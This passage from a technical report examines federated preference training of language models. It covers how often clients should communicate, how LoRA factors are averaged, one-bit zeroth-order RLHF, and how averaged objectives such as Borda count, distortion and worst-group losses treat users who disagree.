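where c is a constant and Cε_a is the adapter-bias term. This is more favourable to the adapters than the printed condition when E is large. At the largest permitted step size, which is proportional to 1/(LE), the printed condition becomes harder to meet with every additional local step, whereas the corrected one does not. The earlier figure of 48, the factor by which the reduction in diversity had to exceed the bias at E = 3, is therefore unreliable.

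With one local step and full participation, the left side of the corrected condition is zero. There is no drift for the adapters to reduce, so they can only add bias to the bound. Averaging after every step with all clients therefore eliminates the error from κ², although it requires much more communication. Jiang and Sarkar motivate their method by arguing that no algorithmic choice within FedDPO can do this. The adapters may still give each client a better model in this setting, but the convergence bound does not measure that benefit.

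## How often clients should communicate

Averaging after every step avoids client drift but requires each client to send a message at every step. A client's total traffic is the number of rounds multiplied by the size of its messages, so it can be reduced in two ways. Clients can train for longer between rounds and accept some drift, or they can keep communicating after every step but send far less each time, even as little as a single bit.

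The standard bound gives a rough limit on how long a local phase can last before drift costs anything. With full participation, keeping the batch noise below a tolerance ε requires a step size of at most about εN/(Lζ_g²), and keeping the drift below ε requires ηE to be at most about √ε/(Lκ). Clients can use the largest step size that satisfies the noise condition as long as E is no more than about

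E* = ζ_g² / (Nκ√ε).

Up to E*, taking more local steps per round reduces the number of rounds proportionally, so the total number of steps stays the same. Beyond E*, clients must make each step smaller as they take more of them, so the number of rounds stops falling. Clients can take more local steps per round when feedback is noisy, but need to take fewer when they differ strongly from each other. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* reports the same pattern for a related algorithm. With local steps proportional to 1/√ε, the number of rounds grows only as 1/ε^(3/2), while the total number of steps grows as 1/ε², as in centralised training.

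Nobody knows L, κ or ζ_g for a real language model and real users, so the useful number of local steps has to come from experiments.

### Jiang's experiments

Jiang varied the number of local steps, the number of participating clients and the delay one at a time. Five clients, each with 120 preference pairs, trained DistilGPT-2 for 80 rounds, with batches of four pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The default was three local steps. The table gives the approximate stationarity gap or gradient norm at the end of training.

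| What varied | Values | SHP | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local steps per round | 1 / 3 / 6 | 0.87 / 0.096 / 0.039 | 1.00 / 0.46 / 0.16 |
| Clients per round | 1 / 3 / 5 | 0.56 / 0.29 / 0.10 | 1.0 / 0.65 / 0.67 |
| Maximum delay in rounds | 0 / 2 / 5 | 0.30 / 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

More local steps gave a smaller gap on both datasets. Jiang concludes that drift is negligible at this learning rate and that E "should be set generously". If training is limited to 80 rounds, the results favour six local steps over one. But they don't show that drift is harmless, because six local steps also mean six times as much training. Each client took 480 steps and went through its pairs 16 times with E = 6, compared with 80 steps and 2.7 times with E = 1.

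Two parabola clients from the earlier example show how much depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Their shared optimum is 0.8. If training starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, the shared model reaches these values:

| Local steps E | After 2 rounds | After 10 steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.507 | 0.718 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.497 |

If the number of rounds is fixed at two, taking five local steps per round brings the model closer to the optimum than taking one, as in Jiang's results. But when the total number of steps is fixed at ten, every increase in E, the number of local steps per round, leaves the model further from the optimum. An experiment that fixes only the number of rounds can therefore make additional local steps look beneficial even when clients drift substantially.

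Jiang's comparison with centralised training has the same weakness. Training on the pooled data performed worst of all the methods, although it has no client drift. Jiang explains that it processed four pairs per step, while the five federated clients together processed twenty and took several local steps per round. The existing runs allow a fairer comparison of E = 3 and E = 6, because the E = 6 model at round 40 and the E = 3 model at round 80 had both taken 240 steps.

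Jiang also does not describe a rule for separating the clients' pairs by preference, so the results may provide little evidence about users whose preferences conflict.

#### Effects of AdamW and clipping

Jiang attributes the small drift to the bound's factor of η², which is 10⁻⁸ here. That reasoning applies to plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. At the start of training, every parameter with a non-negligible gradient moves by about the learning rate. With 82 million parameters, each step covers a total distance of about 0.9, while a plain step with the gradient clipped to length 1 would cover at most 0.0001. The local models can therefore drift much further apart than the bound suggests.

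AdamW can move the shared model in the wrong direction even at E = 1. Suppose the slopes of five clients' losses in one parameter are +1, +1, +1, +1 and −6. Their mean is −0.4, so raising the parameter lowers the shared loss. But AdamW's first step moves the parameter the same distance on every client, in whichever direction lowers that client's own loss. Four clients lower the parameter and one raises it, so the average falls and the shared loss rises. Client drift doesn't cause this error, since all five clients start from the same point.

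The published gaps also seem to be capped. Jiang clipped gradients to length 1, and several runs on HH-RLHF stay at almost exactly 1.0 for all 80 rounds. With nearly the same setup, Jiang and Sarkar measured an initial gradient diversity of about 1,500 on SHP, which is impossible if every client's gradient has length 1 or less. If Jiang recorded the gradients after clipping, a value of 1.0 means "1 or more". The run with E = 1 that Jiang describes as failing to converge may then have made progress that does not appear in the plot.

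Jiang repeated the test of local steps on HH-RLHF with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1. The final gap again fell as E rose from 1 to 6, but all gaps were larger at 0.1 than at 0.01, and E = 3 sometimes had a larger gradient than E = 1. Jiang sees this as a sign that drift is no longer negligible. But with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.1 can change a weight by 0.1 in one step, five times the standard deviation of GPT-2's weights before any training. Such steps probably damage the language model whatever the number of local steps. A small gradient afterwards would be weak evidence that training had worked, because the DPO gradient also vanishes when the margins become very large.

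#### Participation and delay

On SHP, the gap fell as more clients took part. Jiang plots it against 1/S, fits a straight line and takes the fit as confirmation that the remaining gap comes from batch noise, which is proportional to 1/S. But the error from clients left out of a round is proportional to

(N − S)/((N − 1)S) = N/((N − 1)S) − 1/(N − 1),

which is also a straight line in 1/S. The plot therefore can't separate noisy batches from differences between clients. The fit is loose as well. The line of best fit misses the values for three and five clients by 0.05 to 0.07, and on HH-RLHF the gap with five clients is no smaller than with three.

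The results also vary between runs whose described settings are the same. On HH-RLHF, the run with three local steps ended at 0.46 in one experiment, and the run with all five clients ended at about 0.67 in another. This difference of about 0.2 is larger than some of the effects that Jiang interprets, although each experiment used three random seeds.

On SHP, a delay of up to two rounds more than doubled the final value, and a delay of up to five rounds did little further harm. On HH-RLHF, the value ended at about 1.0 with either delay, which appears to be its maximum. Part of the harm comes from the way Jiang's server combines stale models.

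Delay also depends on how often clients communicate. If a phone needs ten minutes to finish training and the server starts a new round every two minutes, the phone's result is five rounds old when it arrives. With ten-minute rounds, it would be at most one round old. Each shorter round changes the model less, though, so counting rounds overstates how outdated the result is.

### An experiment that would isolate drift

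To measure how much drift harms training, an experimenter would keep the total number of steps RE fixed and vary only how often the clients communicate. With 480 steps, for instance, the runs could be 480 rounds of 1 step, 80 rounds of 6, 20 rounds of 24 and 4 rounds of 120. Each run would need its own tuned step size, because long local phases may work better with smaller steps.

The clients would hold opposing preferences. For example, three would want full answers to borderline requests and two would want refusals. The groups should be unequal because the symmetry of equal and opposite groups can hide drift. One control run would assign the same preference pairs to clients at random, and another would divide them by topic, which can cause more drift than opposite labels. The experimenter would compare the runs on the unclipped gradient of the shared loss and on each group's accuracy on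 new pairs.

None of the recent papers discussed here reports this experiment, but several contain parts of it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HO-FL*, come closest to holding the work constant. They trained a text classifier with 1, 5 and 10 local steps per round over 800, 160 and 80 rounds, so each run had 800 local steps. Accuracy was between 86.4 and 86.6 per cent in all three runs. Clients could therefore communicate one-tenth as often with almost no loss of accuracy, but the clients' data were IID, which removes the main source of drift.

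In *FedPOB* (2025), clients search for good prompts instead of training a model's weights. The best score after 20 iterations was lower when clients communicated less often, but the method still performed well.

*PubSwap* (Nayak, Askin and colleagues, 2026) tested between 10 and 120 local steps of reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, where clients may have different problems but agree on which answers are correct. Koo and colleagues separated clients by preference, into helpfulness and harmlessness groups, but compared methods rather than numbers of local steps. Jiang and colleagues gave three clients mostly HH-RLHF data and two mostly SHP data, but always used eight local steps. *FIRM* (2025), which balances several objectives within each client, also keeps the number of local updates fixed.

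### Long local phases in pretraining

The best evidence for long local phases comes from pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues let eight workers train separately for 500 steps at a time with AdamW. The server treated the workers' average change as a gradient and applied it with momentum. The resulting model performed as well as one whose workers communicated after every step, with 500 times less communication. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that the approach still works well as models grow, and that a well-tuned version can outperform ordinary parallel training.

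Douillard and colleagues also tested giving workers different kinds of text, and the final models were about as good as when the text was divided randomly. This is encouraging for clients who differ mainly in their prompts. A programmer's documents and a nurse's documents both help a model predict text, and their preference pairs could likewise both help it answer questions.

The DiLoCo result is weaker evidence about clients with opposing preferences. All DiLoCo workers have the same task, and training on one worker's text seldom directly reverses what another has learned. Preference clients, however, may train the model to rank the same two answers in opposite orders. The usual measure in pretraining is also average prediction error, which would not show that a model had come to favour one group of users at another's expense.

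The amount of data matters as well. Pretraining workers have so much text that they can take 500 steps without repeating much of it. A Chatbot Arena user with 13 preference pairs and a batch size of 8 would go through them about 300 times in 500 steps. That client's margins would keep growing long after the model had learned the user's choices. Finally, DiLoCo's workers are reliable machines that can all take part in every round, unlike most phones.

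### The size of a message

Adapters can reduce the amount of data sent in each round without changing the number of rounds. Jiang and colleagues calculate that sending a model of 70 billion parameters at 4 bytes each takes 280 gigabytes per client per round. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, a LoRA adapter of rank ρ has ρ(d + k) parameters instead of dk.

The table applies this formula to rank-16 adapters on a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-2-70B, which has 80 layers. The times assume a 100 megabit per second connection.

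| What a client sends | Numbers | Size at 4 bytes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole model | 70 billion | 280 GB | 6.2 hours |
| adapters on seven matrices per layer | 207 million | 828 MB | 66 seconds |
| adapters on two attention matrices per layer | 33 million | 131 MB | 10 seconds |

The adapters are therefore about 340 to 2,100 times smaller than the model. Jiang and colleagues also give adapter sizes for a model of 7 billion parameters, but their figures are inconsistent. They write that rank 16 reduces communication about 2,000-fold, and elsewhere that the adapter has 168 million parameters (670 megabytes), which is a reduction of only about 42-fold. For a model with LLaMA-2-7B's dimensions, the formula gives 8.4 million parameters (34 megabytes) for two matrices per layer and 40 million (160 megabytes) for seven.

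At these sizes, a company or hospital could feasibly run hundreds of rounds. A lower rank would reduce communication further, but Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody knows what rank DPO needs. The adapter has to raise the probability of one answer and lower that of another, which may require several independent directions of change.

### The error from averaging LoRA factors

Adapters introduce an error of their own, because the server usually averages their two factors separately. Suppose two clients have trained these adapters of rank 1:

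- client 1: A₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ and B₁ = (1, 0), so A₁B₁ = [1 0; 0 0]
- client 2: A₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ and B₂ = (0, 1), so A₂B₂ = [0 0; 0 1]

The average of the two products is [½ 0; 0 ½], where the semicolon separates rows. If the server averages the factors first, it gets A = (½, ½)ᵀ and B = (½, ½), whose product is [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]. Each client's change has shrunk from a half to a quarter, and the two entries that neither client changed are no longer zero.

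For equally weighted clients, the difference is

mean(A_iB_i) − ĀB̄ = mean[(A_i − Ā)(B_i − B̄)],

where the bars denote averages. It is zero if the clients agree on either factor. Clients who agree on the product can still cause an error, because (−A)(−B) = AB. If one client held A and B and another held −A and −B, their changes to the model would be identical, but averaging the factors would erase both. This is unlikely within one round, since all clients start from the same factors.

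Both factors move away from their starting values by an amount roughly proportional to ηE, so the difference grows as η²E². At E = 1 with plain gradient steps, averaging the factors does no harm, because it gives exactly the result of one step on the pooled loss with A and B as the parameters. Long local phases increase both ordinary client drift and the mismatch between the factors.

Several methods avoid the mismatch:

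- FFA-LoRA (2024) freezes the factor that starts with random values and trains only the other. All clients then share one factor, so the average is exact and the message is half as large, but the adapter can express fewer changes.
- RoLoRA (2025) alternates between the factors, training one in one round and the other in the next. Each average is exact, and both factors can still learn.
- FLoRA (2024) places the clients' factors side by side. The combined adapter reproduces the sum of their products exactly, but its rank, and so the download, grows with the number of clients.
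- FedEx-LoRA (2024) averages the factors separately and adds the missing difference to the frozen weights.

With DPO, a client can save memory by keeping one copy of the model and switching off the adapter whenever it needs the reference policy. This no longer restores the original reference if the server has merged some of the trained updates into the frozen weights, as can happen with FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA. The client must then store the merged updates separately or keep a second copy of the model.

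Many researchers accept the error. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the factors separately is inexact, but do it because it keeps the messages small. This is probably reasonable with few local steps, although they also test phases of up to 120 steps.

### One-bit answers: Par-S²ZPO

Clients can send even less if they only report whether a proposed change to the model is an improvement. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called Par-S²ZPO. The algorithm is "zeroth-order", meaning that it compares outcomes and never computes a gradient, so a client needs only enough memory to run the model, not to train it by backpropagation.

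The server divides the d parameters of the policy into N blocks and assigns one to each client. Each update then has four steps.

1. The server draws a random vector v of d entries, each +1 or −1, and sends it to all clients.
2. Client i makes a second version of the policy by adding μv to the parameters in its own block, where μ is a small distance.
3. The client lets both versions act and asks a panel of people which results they prefer. It sends the majority's answer, +1 for the changed version or −1 for the original.
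4. The server and all clients move each block along v if the answer was +1 and against v if it was −1.

Dividing the parameters among clients gives more information per update. Suppose raising one parameter improves the policy by 3 per unit and raising another improves it by 1. A single client that changes both at once measures only whether the combined change helps. The first parameter's larger effect always determines that result, so the second parameter moves in the right direction only half the time, and the average improvement is 3 per unit of step size. If two clients test one parameter each, both parameters move in the right direction and the improvement is 4.

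One update takes d + N bits of communication, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of clients. For the adapter with 33 million parameters, the random vector takes 4.1 megabytes and each client's answer takes one bit. The clients could also generate the vector themselves from a shared random seed, which would make the download negligible. There is no client drift, because every client applies the same update at once.

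#### The convergence rate

Wang and colleagues bound the average gradient norm after R updates. If the gradient is spread about evenly over the blocks, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

√d · [ √(H/(RN)) + √e_D + √e_n ].

H is the length of an episode, e_D reflects how small a difference people can reliably detect from D episodes, and e_n is the voting error when the panel compares n pairs of batches. Only the first term shrinks with more updates. Better comparisons can reduce the error that remains from the other two.

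The first term depends on the product RN, so fifteen clients need a fifteenth as many updates as one client. Adding clients therefore saves time and communication, but the total number of comparisons, and so the human effort, stays the same.

The factor √d is a serious obstacle for language models because the number of updates must grow in proportion to the number of parameters to keep the first term the same size. This is a worst-case result, and fine-tuning may depend on far fewer than d directions. Still, Chen and colleagues write that purely zeroth-order federated methods typically need orders of magnitude more steps and rounds than gradient-based ones.

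Frequent small messages can add up to more traffic than occasional large ones. One hundred rounds with the 131-megabyte adapter use 26 gigabytes, counting upload and download. Par-S²ZPO reaches that amount after about 6,400 updates if the server sends the full random vector. A shared seed would solve the traffic problem, but each update would still require new human judgements of two versions of the current policy. Stored preference pairs cannot supply these judgements, and a user who has made 13 choices is unlikely to make thousands more.

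#### Experiments with simulated robots

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, rather than on a language model. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each client had a simulated panel of 100 members, whose probability of preferring the better-performing behaviour depended on the difference in reward.

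The table shows the final reward for different numbers of clients, averaged over 20 runs with the same total number of comparisons.

| Robot | 1 client | 5 clients | 10 clients | 15 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,395 | 4,399 | 4,422 | 4,425 |
| Hopper | 2,625 | 2,658 | 2,595 | 2,583 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Walker2D | 2,434 | 2,649 | 2,553 | 2,651 |

Performance hardly changed with the number of clients, apart from some improvement on Walker2D, even though runs with fifteen clients made only a fifteenth as many updates as runs with one. This agrees with the theory. However, the tested version included an extra safeguard. A panel at the server compared the policy before and after each update, and the server rejected updates that made it worse. After three rejections in a row, the server halved the step size and the perturbation distance.

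With five clients, Par-S²ZPO also outperformed a FedAvg-based version on all four robots. In that version, every client changed the whole network at random and the server averaged the directions the clients preferred. This was also a zeroth-order method, with no local gradient training, so the result does not show that one-bit messages work better than long phases of local training.

All panels in these experiments had the same preferences. If clients disagree, the division into blocks becomes a problem, because each client alone decides how its block changes, so different layers would reflect different clients' preferences. Reassigning the blocks at random for every update would give each client an equal say over time, but one-bit answers would still give slight and strong preferences the same weight.

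### Combining long phases with small messages

Nayak and colleagues let clients exchange information between averaging rounds without sending parameters. At regular intervals during local training, all clients answer the same public questions and send their answers to the server. A client that got fewer than half of its answers right replaces some of the wrong ones with correct answers from other clients, then trains on the mixture. The text is small compared with an adapter, and the shared questions are meant to limit drift. The method outperformed standard baselines in mathematics and medicine. But it needs an agreed way to identify correct answers, which clients with conflicting preferences do not have.

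In Chen and colleagues' method, each client trains the upper layers of the model by backpropagation and the lower layers by a zeroth-order method, which tests random changes, for several local steps per round. The client uploads the changes to the upper layers in full, but for the lower layers it sends only one number per random change. The server has the random seeds, so it can reconstruct the lower-layer changes from these numbers. The method reduced peak memory by up to 77 per cent on the weakest devices, but clients still had to download the whole updated model in each round.

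Devices with more memory can train more layers with gradients, so their updates are less noisy. The server therefore selects them more often, which speeds up training but gives their data more weight. The convergence bound includes a bias term from this selection, which grows with the differences between clients and does not shrink with more rounds. In preference training, owners of better phones would have more influence on the shared model.

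## What an averaged objective aims at when users disagree

Even without client drift, more rounds of training only bring the model closer to the minimum of the averaged loss. They do not change where that minimum lies, or whether it is a good compromise between users who disagree.

### The mean of the users' choices

In an invented example, users choose between a concise and a detailed answer. For 60 per cent of them the concise answer is worth 3 units more, and for the other 40 per cent it is worth 5 units less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks the concise answer with probability σ(3), or 95.3 per cent, and the second with probability σ(−5), or 0.7 per cent. If every user has the same weight, the averaged loss is lowest where the model's prediction equals the mean of these probabilities:

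0.6 × 0.9526 + 0.4 × 0.0067 = 0.574.

The mean difference in utility has the opposite sign:

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2.

The model therefore learns to favour the concise answer, although the detailed one is worth more on average. A prediction of 0.574 corresponds to a margin of 0.30. With DPO at β = 0.2, a policy that initially gave each answer half the time would give the concise one 82 per cent of the time after training. The policy that maximises mean utility, with the same penalty for leaving the reference, would give the concise answer 27 per cent of the time. The 0.574 figure also doesn't describe any individual, since every user in the example has a firm preference.

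More anonymous comparisons would not help. If all users gained 0.30 units from the concise answer, they would also choose it 57.4 per cent of the time, so the data would look the same in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no method can always learn the ranking by mean utility from anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous function links utilities to choices.

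With extreme client drift, the server would average the clients' log-odds, as in the earlier two-client example, and the result would be exactly the mean utility of −0.2. This is impractical as a remedy because each client would have to judge the same pair many times.

### Borda count

With three or more answers, a single set of scores usually cannot match all the mean choice probabilities at once. Let r_a be the score of answer a, and p_ab the share of users' choices that favour a over b. If users compare all pairs equally often, setting the derivative of the averaged loss with respect to r_a to zero gives

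Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p_ab,

where b runs over the other answers. The fitted model thus gets each answer's total win rate right, even if it gets single match-ups wrong. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. This average win rate is the Borda count, named after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

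Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data, uniformly chosen pairs and a model that can score each answer independently. Shirali and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO, where ranking answers by how much training has raised their probability relative to the reference model gives the same order as the Borda count.

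Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A minority need the information badly. Answers that leave out the grant get the higher Borda count, even though mean utility is higher when it is included.

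Apart from some unusual cases, the two rankings agree if departures from mean utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. This is a reasonable description of random noise, but it does not fit the Pell Grant example, where one answer divides users far more than the other.

An example from Shirali and colleagues has three equally common types of user who judge summaries:

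| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Mean utility | Wins against each alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.7% against medium, 50% against long |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% against both |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.7% against medium, 50% against short |

DPO ranks the medium summary first, though it has the lowest mean utility. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity. But the win rates here are so close to even that DPO would barely change the policy.

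The Borda count also depends on which answers people compare. In another of their examples, the top answer changes when the share of a third answer in the comparisons rises from 2 to 4 per cent, although every user's preferences stay the same. They looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using estimated utilities for groups of respondents. A different mix of comparisons could change the ranking in 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top choice in 136. In federated training the server has little control over this mix, because it depends on the pairs each client has stored.

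### How much utility the average can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the loss of utility can be. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility that was possible.

Gölz and colleagues assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user picks answer a over answer b with probability σ(k(u_a − u_b)). The constant k is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. They write k as β, but this report uses β for DPO's constant. They study one prompt at a time, with a policy that can represent any distribution over the answers.

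If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

even with unlimited users. The factor is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10.

A few strong preferences can produce the same votes as many weak ones. For k = 5, suppose 20 per cent of users value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80 per cent value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Comparisons between a and any other answer then split almost exactly evenly, but the average utility of a is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08. If there are a hundred answers, the votes are no use for identifying a.

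The bounds for particular methods depend on how far the policy may move from the reference:

- Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average, attains the optimal factor in every setting they study.
- RLHF and DPO, when free to move as far as they like, have a worst-case distortion of at least about k for large k and at most the square of the optimal factor, which is 6.4 for k = 5.
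- When RLHF and DPO have to stay near the reference, their worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with k.

These are worst cases. The concise and detailed answers fit the model with k = 5 and average utilities of 0.36 and 0.40 respectively, so choosing the concise answer gives a distortion of only 1.11. Nash learning would also choose the concise answer, which wins 57.4 per cent of comparisons.

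The exponential case arises only when the comparison data differ greatly from what the reference policy writes. With k = 10, suppose that two users in 10,000 value answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Answer c almost always beats both a and b, but b wins 0.025 per cent of its comparisons with c, slightly more than a's 0.022 per cent. If c appears in the data 22,000 times as often as a or b, these rare wins determine the scores, and b ranks above a. If the reference policy almost never writes c, a policy that has to stay close to it can only choose between a and b. RLHF trains it to write b, which has one five-hundredth of a's average utility.

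#### The reply in defence of RLHF

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author with the original paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to this mismatch rather than to RLHF itself. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits the range of the learned rewards. Let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. When the penalty for leaving the reference policy is in what they call a representative regime, the worst-case distortion is of order kB, up to logarithmic factors. Because B is a logarithm, it is only 4.6 for a hundredfold mismatch and 9.2 for a ten-thousandfold one. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order k, which is optimal up to a constant.

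The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open, and their exponential example uses an extreme mismatch without clipping. The reply's result suggests collecting judgements on the reference policy's own answers in federated training. Most of the federated experiments described earlier use stored answers from other people or models, so some mismatch is likely. DPO also has no separate reward to clip, and the guarantee may not extend to FedDPO.

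### What clients know that a pooled file does not

The impossibility results concern anonymous data, but a federated client has information about which comparisons came from the same person. FedDPO doesn't use that information when clients average after every step, because doing so amounts to training on the pooled comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues describe three ways to use such information. The first corrects DPO's predicted choice probability for the variance of utility differences between users, which the trainer can estimate from pairs of comparisons by the same person. With mean difference D and variance V, the corrected prediction is

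σ(D) + ½σ''(D)V.

In the example of concise and detailed answers, V is 15.4, and the corrected prediction equals the observed 0.574 at D ≈ −0.1, which has the right sign but half the right size. The prediction also equals 0.574 at D near −2.4 and 2.8, because the approximation is poor when users differ this much.

Another method is exact, but it requires one user of each type to judge every pair and trains only on pairs where they all agree. Since σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, the odds that a unanimous panel chose the first answer are e raised to the sum of its members' utility differences. If three users on a panel gain 3 units from the first answer and two lose 5, the sum is −1, five times the mean of −0.2, and the panel would be unanimous about once in 7,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly must discard every pair on which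 the types disagree if it is to reliably find the best policy for mean utility.

They therefore suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the comparisons with the average and then running DPO. Federated data is already sorted by person, so this method would suit federated clients better than it would a central trainer. The method needs enough data to estimate how strongly each person prefers one answer to another, and 13 pairs are too few.

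### Weighting by data or by person

FedAvg usually weights clients by their number of pairs, so its optimum is the mean over comparisons rather than over people. Suppose the users who prefer detailed answers each supply three times as many pairs as the others. Their weight rises from 40 per cent to two thirds, and the model's prediction falls from 0.574 to 0.322, which means the model now favours detailed answers.

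This hardly affects convergence. If two groups have weights q and 1 − q and their gradients are a distance d apart, the weighted gradient diversity is q(1 − q)d², which falls from 0.24d² to 0.22d² in the example. When drift limits progress, the number of rounds in the standard bound is proportional to κ, the square root of the diversity, so it falls by about 4 per cent. Diversity is lowest when one group has nearly all the weight, and training then converges quickly because the others barely count.

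Equal weights give each person the same influence but increase statistical error. If one client has 5 pairs and another has 100, equal weighting makes the sampling variance of the average gradient about 5.5 times as high as weighting by pairs, because half of the average then comes from five choices.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Another family of methods replaces the average with the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

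minimise over θ the largest L_g(θ).

Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri and colleagues proposed in 2019, minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures of clients' data. Group-robust preference optimization minimises the highest DPO loss among groups of users, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest expected reward of any group. Training typically alternates between improving the model and giving more weight to the groups that are doing badly.

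When two groups disagree about one pair, raising the margin m above zero increases the loss of one group, and lowering it below zero increases the loss of the other. The larger of the two losses is therefore smallest at m = 0, where the prediction is 0.5. This holds whether the groups make up 60 and 40 per cent of users or 99 and 1 per cent.

The table compares this rule with others for the concise and detailed answers. Each user's less preferred answer counts as zero, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and there is no penalty for departing from that policy.

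| Objective | Share of concise answers | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged preference loss | 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Mean utility | 0% | 0 | 5.0 | 2.00 |
| Worst group's preference loss | 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.90 |
| Worst group's expected utility | 62.5% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.88 |
| Separate policies | 100% or 0% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.80 |

Here the worst-group rules reduce mean utility only slightly and leave both groups with something. But the fourth row depends on where each group's utility scale starts, which comparisons do not determine. Adding 2 units to the larger group's utility for both answers leaves every choice probability unchanged but lowers the share of concise answers that equalises the groups from 62.5 to 37.5 per cent. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem, which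 rules out the minimum.

Worst-group rules can also let noisy groups determine the result. If one group labels a pair at random, its loss is lowest at m = 0, where it equals log 2. The worst-group optimum is then m = 0 however clearly the other groups prefer one answer, so the model learns nothing about that pair. Subtracting the lowest loss each group could reach from its actual loss reduces this effect. If the careful group prefers one answer 95 per cent of the time, the predicted probability of that answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But the lowest attainable loss is hard to estimate for a client with few pairs, because a model can fit them almost perfectly.

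Convergence becomes harder when the rule shifts weight to a minority. With two firmly opposed groups of 95 and 5 per cent, averaging gives a diversity of 0.0475d². Near the worst-group optimum their weights are about equal, so diversity is about 0.25d² and the drift-limited bound is roughly 2.3 times as many rounds, not counting those needed to find the weights. The objective also has kinks where one group replaces another as the worst off, so the bounds for smooth losses do not apply directly.

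Each client has to report its loss as well, though that is only one number. With 10 of 747 clients in a round, the server would often have no recent report from a small group. A softer rule is the combination from which Srewa and colleagues developed their adaptive weights,

(1/a) log[(1/G) Σ exp(a r_g)],

where r_g is the reward of group g and G is the number of groups. It approaches the mean as a approaches zero and the minimum as a becomes very negative, without kinks in between.

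### Separate policies

In the table, separate policies give both groups everything they want. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives conditions under which something similar is possible for many overlapping groups. Its algorithm trains one policy whose answers depend on a user's group memberships. For every group at once, this policy asymptotically matches the optimal distortion factor of Gölz and colleagues, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

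They tested it in a centralized setting, on people's ratings of four coffees with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy. However, if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst-case factor is the same as for one policy.

Separating users into groups leaves small groups with less data. For T comparisons and a group that makes up a share p of users, the main statistical error is proportional to 1/√(Tp). To reach the same error, a group with 1 per cent of users therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons across the whole population as a group containing everyone.

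The same trade-off affects federated training. Gradient diversity is the sum of diversity within groups and diversity between them, and training a separate model for each group removes the between-group part. But each model then averages batch noise over fewer clients. With three equal groups, training takes about three times as many rounds if noise is the limit, but fewer rounds if drift is the limit and the groups differ substantially. Keeping part of the model private, as in FedPDPO, is a compromise that preserves some of the averaging.

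### The defence of a common rule

Separate policies require the system to identify each user. A public chatbot without accounts cannot do this, so it needs some rule for answering everyone. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable even when personalisation is possible, if a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

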